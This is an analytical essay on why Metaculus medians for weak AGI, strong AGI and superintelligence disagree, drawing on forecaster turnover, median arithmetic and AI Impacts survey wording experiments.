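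The direct forecast is always shorter than the spread, and it doesn't reliably move with it. Between November 2024 and the following summer, the spread grew while the forecast wait shrank, and the two moved in opposite directions again between October 2025 and March 2026. An older mismatch was far larger. The weak median was 2027 and the strong one 2038, yet forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. People had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice by then.

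The interval forecasts also help date the pairs of medians. Anthony's copy with 1,523 forecasters shows the same 42.2 months as a copy of the interval question with news from mid-November 2024, so its pair probably dates from then. The forum post's pair, which also appears in *Forecasting AGI*, has a weak median of April 2026. That fits 2023 or early 2024 better than early 2025, when the weak median was in late 2026. If the pair dates from the start of 2024, its remaining-time ratio would be about 3 instead of 5.

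Barnett's related question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, is about a "superintelligent oracle", which usually means a system that only answers questions. The median was 19.7 months in late 2024, less than half the forecast wait for superintelligence at the time. The shorter wait makes sense because an oracle doesn't need to do physical tasks such as playing football.

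The order reverses at the upper quartile. In late October 2025, the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle on casens's page and 135 months for superintelligence on Anthony's. If any superintelligence could also serve as an oracle, one group with consistent beliefs could not hold both views. But the two groups differed, since 240 people had forecast one question and 332 the other.

### What the arithmetic of medians can explain

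The gap between two medians need not equal the median wait, and the two can differ a lot when the wait is unrelated to when weak AGI arrives. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2 or 6 years, and strong AGI independently follows 1, 2 or 12 years later, again with equal chances. The table gives the number of years until strong AGI arrives in each of the nine cases.

| Weak AGI arrives in | Wait of 1 year | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 12 years |
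|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 years | 7 | 8 | 18 |

The median time to weak AGI is 2 years and the median wait from weak to strong AGI is also 2 years, but the median time to strong AGI is 7 years. The spread between the weak and strong AGI medians is therefore 5 years, more than double the median wait. This happens because delays can exceed their median by much more than they can fall below it, and a long delay at either stage is enough to make strong AGI late.

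The effect disappears if a longer wait for weak AGI always comes with a longer wait between weak and strong AGI. For example, if weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2 or 6 years, and strong AGI follows 1, 2 or 12 years later, respectively, then strong AGI arrives in 2, 4 or 18 years. The median is 2 years for weak AGI and 4 for strong AGI, so the spread is 2 years, which equals the median wait between them.

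For the real questions, it is possible to set an outer limit without knowing how the delays are related. Let $t_{75}$ be the upper quartile of the weak date and $d_{75}$ the upper quartile of the wait for superintelligence. Each has a 25% chance of being exceeded, so

$$P(T_s \le t_{75} + d_{75}) \ge 1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5,$$

provided that the strong criteria are met no later than superintelligence arrives. The strong median can't be later than $t_{75} + d_{75}$. In late October 2025 this limit was August 2042, nine years after the actual strong median. The medians may look odd together, but they don't contradict each other.

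For a more realistic estimate, we can fit a smooth, right-skewed curve through the October quartiles for the weak date and another through those for the wait, and assume that the wait doesn't depend on the weak date. The median for superintelligence is then about 68 months after the weak median, even though the median wait is only 33 months. The strong median was also 68 months after the weak one, so the arithmetic could explain the whole mismatch, but only if superintelligence arrives at about the same time as strong AGI. The latest quartiles give about 55 months, compared with an actual spread of 38.

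This is probably too generous. If AI progress is slow, weak AGI should be late and the next stage should take longer too, which weakens the effect. A late start could instead mean more computing power and a quicker second stage, but on most accounts the delays should go together at least somewhat. The arithmetic could still easily explain the latest mismatch of 10 months and a good part of the 35 months in October 2025. It can't plausibly explain eleven years against ten months. With unrelated delays, that would require nearly every wait longer than ten months to be longer than about ten years.

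The spread can also shrink when people become surer about weak AGI and change no other view. Suppose the latest arrival of weak AGI in the example moves from 6 years to 3. The median for weak AGI and the median wait both stay at 2 years, but the median for strong AGI falls from 7 years to 4, which reduces the spread from 5 years to 2.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. The upper quartile for the weak question was about 45 months after the median in Metaculus's copy from June, and 26 months after it in the latest copy. Some of the fall in the spread from 56 months to 38 could therefore come from forecasters becoming more confident that weak AGI won't take very long, with no change in the expected wait after it. Under the threshold model, the same fall would mean faster growth.

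### Different people on each question

The interval question has 357 forecasters and each main question has 1,800 or 1,900, so at most a fifth of the forecasters on either main question can also have forecast the interval.

The people who forecast on the interval question may be unusual. Its tags include Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, all known for writing about how quickly AI might go from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Visitors who arrive through that debate might think about AI that improves itself, while visitors to the strong question think about a robot assembling car parts. They don't all expect a quick transition, though. In Metaculus's copy from July 2025, the interval forecast had a lower quartile of about 8 months, but also a 12% chance of a wait of more than 50 years.

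A commenter on the forum post suggested that the pool of forecasters was too small and too poorly motivated to remove "arbitrage opportunities". The term doesn't quite fit, because nobody can buy one Metaculus forecast and sell another. A trader on a real market could profit from an inconsistency and correct the prices in the process, but a Metaculus forecaster who notices one can only add one more forecast to each question, and may wait decades for the score.

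Small groups can have a large effect, however, because the community median gives recent forecasts more weight. The interval question gained 37 forecasters between November 2024 and July 2025, while its median fell from 42.2 months to 29.9. If the newcomers made the 37 latest forecasts, they had about two thirds of the total weight. Newcomers with a median of roughly 25 months could then have produced the whole fall, even if no earlier forecaster changed their prediction.

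The oracle question is even more sensitive to a single forecast. It had 239 forecasters and a median of 21.2 months in Metaculus's copy from autumn 2025, then 240 forecasters and a median of 22.4 months on 28 October. The newest forecast on a question with that many forecasters has between 3% and 4% of the weight. One pessimistic new forecaster could have moved the median by 1.2 months, although someone else might have revised a forecast in the same weeks.

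Newcomers could also have caused most of the growth in the spread between the main questions, which went from 42 months to 63 between 22 February and 9 August 2025. The strong question gained 242 forecasters in that period, while the weak question gained only about 93 over roughly the same months. If none of the earlier forecasters updated, the newcomers ended up with 95% of the weight on the strong question and about 70% on the weak one.

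It would be a coincidence, though, if two unrelated groups of newcomers had undone the response to o3 in nearly the same proportion on both questions. Some of them were probably the same people, or at least shared a view of AI progress. There is better evidence for summer 2026 that the two questions drew different people. Between the June copy and the latest one, the weak question gained 65 comments and the strong question 16. Comments aren't forecasts, but whatever drew people to the weak question evidently drew fewer to the strong one.

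### Forecasts that nobody went back to revise

Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that keeping all your forecasts up to date is hard and that people forget. Suppose impressive news persuades everyone to halve their estimates. Fifty people revise their forecasts on the strong question, which has 1,800 forecasts, but only five do so on the interval question, which has 300. The revised forecasts then have about 46% of the weight on the strong question and 14% on the interval question. The strong median moves a long way and the interval median hardly moves, although everyone believes the same thing.

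The oracle question looks like a case of this. If the strong median fell after o3 because people expected faster growth, the oracle median should have fallen by a similar percentage. Instead it was 19.1 months in Metaculus's copy from early 2025, almost the same as in November, and only two new people had joined. Perhaps the earlier forecasters decided that o3 made no difference to the wait, but it is at least as likely that they never returned to the question.

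The interval question may have had the opposite problem. The side panel of uganda's *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* shows it at 48 months in September 2024. It fell to 42.2 months in November, and by July 2025 it was another 29 percent lower. The spread between the main questions fell by a similar percentage after o3, but had recovered by August. If people shortened their interval forecasts after o3 and didn't update them when the mood changed, the July interval median would still reflect the mood of February. There is no interval reading from that winter to confirm this.

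Automatic withdrawal won't remove these forecasts soon. The default limit is a tenth of a question's lifetime, which is nearly thirteen years for the interval question because it stays open until 2150. That question opened less than five years ago.

Old forecasts distort the main questions less, because new forecasts arrive often enough to leave the old ones with little weight. But a short lag between updates to the two questions can still affect the spread. If thirty people update the weak question in the week after a model release and the strong question a month later, the spread widens and then shrinks back. A reading from the weeks in between would look like evidence that forecasters had treated the two sets of clauses differently.

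### Following the same people across both questions

The remedy is to compare only people who forecast both questions within the same few weeks. For each such person $j$, take the medians of their own two forecasts and calculate a personal spread,

$$s_j = m_{s,j} - m_{w,j}.$$

The typical value of $s_j$ shows how far apart individual forecasters place the two dates when they answer both questions at about the same time. For people who updated both questions in two separate periods, comparing each person's earlier and later spread helps explain a change in the published spread. If the published spread fell by 18 months while these people's spreads stayed the same, the fall came from a change in who was forecasting. If their own spreads also fell by about 18 months, forecasters changed their minds, and the remaining question is whether they were responding to the clauses, the label or AI progress.

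Forecasters who also answered the interval question are the most useful. If someone's median date for strong AGI is six years after their median for weak AGI, but they expect superintelligence two years after weak AGI, the mismatch can't come from different people answering the questions. Comparing only forecasts made within a two-week window also rules out most of the lag. The remaining explanations would be the arithmetic, a difference in definitions or inconsistency, and a researcher could ask the forecaster which it was.

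A window of two weeks between a forecaster's two forecasts seems reasonable, with a check that the result doesn't change much at one week or four. A one-day window would leave hardly any forecasters in the sample, while a three-month window could allow a major model release between the two forecasts.

The sample would also be small and unusually diligent, since it leaves out people who forecast once and never return. Copying is harder to deal with, because someone who sets both forecasts to the current community median has a personal spread equal to the published one. Enough copiers would make the matched group agree with the crowd simply because they had copied it. Excluding forecasts within a few days of the median would remove most copiers, along with some people who happened to agree.

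The public data don't allow any of this. The Metaculus API gives the history of the combined forecast, and the question pages add only the number of forecasters. Neither shows whether the forty people who moved the weak median in March also moved the strong one. Metaculus must store the individual forecasts to calculate the combined one, so it could release them with codes instead of usernames, or run the comparison itself and publish the result.

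Outsiders can look for periods when few new people joined either question, such as the six weeks in summer 2025 when the weak question gained only 11 forecasters. But the count doesn't show how many existing forecasters revised their dates. A few people give their own dates in the comments, as David Johnston did after Gato, but people who explain themselves in public have probably read the clauses more carefully than most. Researchers could avoid the problems of lag and different crowds by asking a separate group both questions in one sitting, but they would no longer be studying the people behind the Metaculus medians.

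## Experiments that vary the wording directly

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the weak and strong AGI questions never have exactly the same forecasters. A survey can instead randomly assign each person a wording. If two large random groups then give very different dates, the wording must have caused the difference.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some participants got a question about tasks and others got one about occupations (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

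The 1,714 people in the tasks group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 people in the occupations group forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

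Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, much as Metaculus does but without giving recent forecasts extra weight. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, the occupations date should have been the same or earlier, because a machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation. The strong Metaculus question adds a robot and harder exams, so a capability forecaster has a reason to put it later. Here the second threshold is no higher than the first, so no assumption about the speed of AI progress can explain the delay. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI to be better than people at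 everything, including AI research, for several generations before it could take over every job.

The gap has appeared in every edition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives the 2016 waits as 45 years for tasks and 120 for jobs. The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio.hu, gives that edition's medians as 2042 and 2098.

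| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap (years) | Occupations wait divided by tasks wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 45 years away | 120 years away | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest edition responded. Portfolio.hu adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

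The ratios in the last column are surprisingly close to the remaining-time ratio on Metaculus, which has mostly stayed between 2.7 and 4.6. Each survey respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none of them could have set one date relative to the other. Four surveys about events decades away are a loose comparison, but they show that a fairly steady ratio of three or four can arise without anyone comparing two labels. The steady ratio on Metaculus is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed for the label explanation, in which people place "weakly general" AI a fixed fraction of the way to AGI.

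### Perhaps the two definitions really do differ

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and they point out that the two questions differ in more than one word. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the questions "conceptually similar" and admitted that leaving the occupations answers out of the headline forecast biased it. But an occupation may involve more than its separate tasks. A lawyer, for example, also has to decide which task to do next and take responsibility for the result. Someone who doesn't count these as tasks could reasonably give occupations a later date, though it is hard to see why it should be most of a century later.

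Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose that the tasks forecast reaches 80% by 2116. For this assumption alone to explain the gap, the risk of disruption would have to lower that to 50%, so respondents would need to see a nearly 40% chance that something stops AI progress before then. Some researchers may believe that, but it seems high for the average.

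Before answering, the occupations group also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has a typical task in mind. If so, the occupations group was behaving like criteria forecasters, who estimate when the last criterion will be met, and its answer may be the more careful of the two. The Metaculus questions could have a similar effect, since each names a specific obstacle, such as a model car or an Atari game.

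Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and office work when they read "tasks". Their examples of occupations that would be automated late give this little support. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

They may instead have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question's text rules out. Language models drafted most of that report and people checked it, so it is unclear whether a model or a person misread the question. But "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, and a label forecaster would read it that way.

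If 40% of the occupations group put almost all their probability after 2116, the other 60% would have to be about 83% sure of an earlier date for the group's average probability to reach 50% by then. A large minority who think some jobs will stay human for centuries could therefore delay the combined date by decades, so the typical researcher might expect full automation well before 2116.

### Specific tasks hardly moved

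The 2023 survey also repeated 32 specific tasks from the 2022 survey, which makes it possible to check whether people work out the date of a general milestone from the dates of its parts. Between the two surveys, the tasks milestone moved 13 years earlier and the occupations milestone 48 years earlier, which shortened both expected waits by more than a third. The 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

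Researchers expected most of these tasks within ten years, so a one-year change is larger than it looks, but it is still probably closer to a tenth of the expected wait than to a third. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' general view of AI much more than their expectations of what it could soon do. A forecaster who goes by the question's exact criteria could object that only the last task AI masters matters, and that it may not have been among the 32.

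In 2023, researchers put AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, three years later than machines doing every task. That makes the general forecast look odd, but the two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years to solve such a problem. The December 2024 survey that Todd cites, very likely the same AI Impacts edition, gives about 2054 for the mathematics problem. That is 12 years after the date for every task, a gap that is harder to explain by the time needed to solve the problem.

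### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied a year for each. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and supplied a probability for each. Both groups saw the same definition of the milestone, but in 2023 the 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities.

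Earlier editions of the survey found a difference in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years found here. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. The dates listed in a question may themselves influence the answers. Someone with no firm view who sees "10, 20 and 50 years" could take 20 years to be fairly soon and give it a modest probability. If asked instead how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the same person might have written "20 years".

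Prediction markets can have a related problem. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer (2013) found that dividing the same outcomes into different intervals changed market prices. People tend to give each interval something close to an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple way to write this is

$$\hat{p}_i = (1-\lambda)\,p_i + \frac{\lambda}{N},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that someone would give interval $i$ after careful thought, $N$ is the number of intervals and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull toward equal shares.

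Suppose traders would, on reflection, give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 30% later in the 2030s and 20% after that, and that $\lambda$ is 0.2. With these three intervals, the price for 2030 or earlier is about 47 cents. If the market's creator splits the first interval into three, their combined price is 52 cents. The implied median moves from after the end of 2030 to before it, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

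Both effects matter when comparing yes-or-no markets with Metaculus. The two Metaculus questions have the same format, apart from the strong question's shortened range of dates, so the format should affect both medians similarly and explain less of the gap between them.

### Changes of wording that made little difference

Not every rewording has a large effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites the similar answers to these questions, and to a fourth about "extremely bad" outcomes, as evidence that the finding is robust.

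One version of the question asked only about the next 100 years and another had no time limit, yet both had a median of 5%. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger would come within a century, but the medians could also match because respondents reacted to the word "extinction" and ignored the rest of the question.

Grace and colleagues also mention an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so they would probably be harder to sway.

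### The same people, five definitions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave every respondent all the definitions. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person, and avoided the term AGI and similar labels. In some scenarios many specialised systems could share the work, while in others a single system had to do it all.

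| Share of human tasks | Specialised systems together: median years to a 50% chance | One broad system: median years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

These results are roughly what capability forecasters should produce. A harder target never has an earlier median, and requiring a single system adds 7.5 years at the 90% level. At the 99% level, it adds nothing to the median answer but about six years to the combined forecast. Both Metaculus questions also require a unified system, so this requirement could delay both dates considerably without explaining much of the gap between them.

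The survey made it easy for respondents to be consistent, though. The scenarios ran in order from 50% to 99%, and the two 90% scenarios were on the same page, as were the two at 99%. Anyone could see that 99% should take longer than 90%. Since everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, the survey can't show how far apart the dates would have been if each person had seen only one scenario.

The same respondents were less consistent when the form of the question changed. Their median estimate was that AI could do 40% of human tasks in five years and 60% in ten, which would put 50% at about seven and a half years. When asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching 50%, their median answer was ten years away.

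### What applies to Metaculus

Metaculus falls between these two designs. Its forecasters usually open one question at a time, like the AI Impacts respondents, but the side panel often shows the other question's median. Anyone who notices it can at least put the two dates in a sensible order. A gap as odd as the one between tasks and occupations would probably attract complaints on Metaculus, but complaints didn't remove the mismatch between the two AGI medians and the forecast wait for superintelligence.

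Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus users are scored on their forecasts, which gives them a reason to read the clauses, and regular users have practice in doing so. This incentive is stronger on the weak question, where the latest median is about a year away, than on the strong one. But traders also gain from being right, and their prices still depended on how the outcomes were divided.

Survey respondents answer once, whereas a Metaculus user who misread a clause in 2022 can correct the forecast later. But if the first forecasters relied on the title and others copied their forecasts, the effect of the misreading could last for years, even if many later visitors read every word.

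The size of the effect may not transfer either, because different groups can answer the same wording very differently. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and 2037 for the public. Yet all three groups forecast nearly the same task length for the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours. So a wording effect of 69 years among AI researchers is a poor guide to how many months wording adds to the spread on Metaculus.

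A direct test could randomly assign regular forecasters to four groups and show each group a version of the strong question's text. Two groups would see the car clause and two would not. Within each pair, one group would see the title "general AI system" and the other a neutral title such as "system that passes the tests below". Hiding the community median from half of each group would show how much the effect of either change shrinks when forecasters can copy the median.
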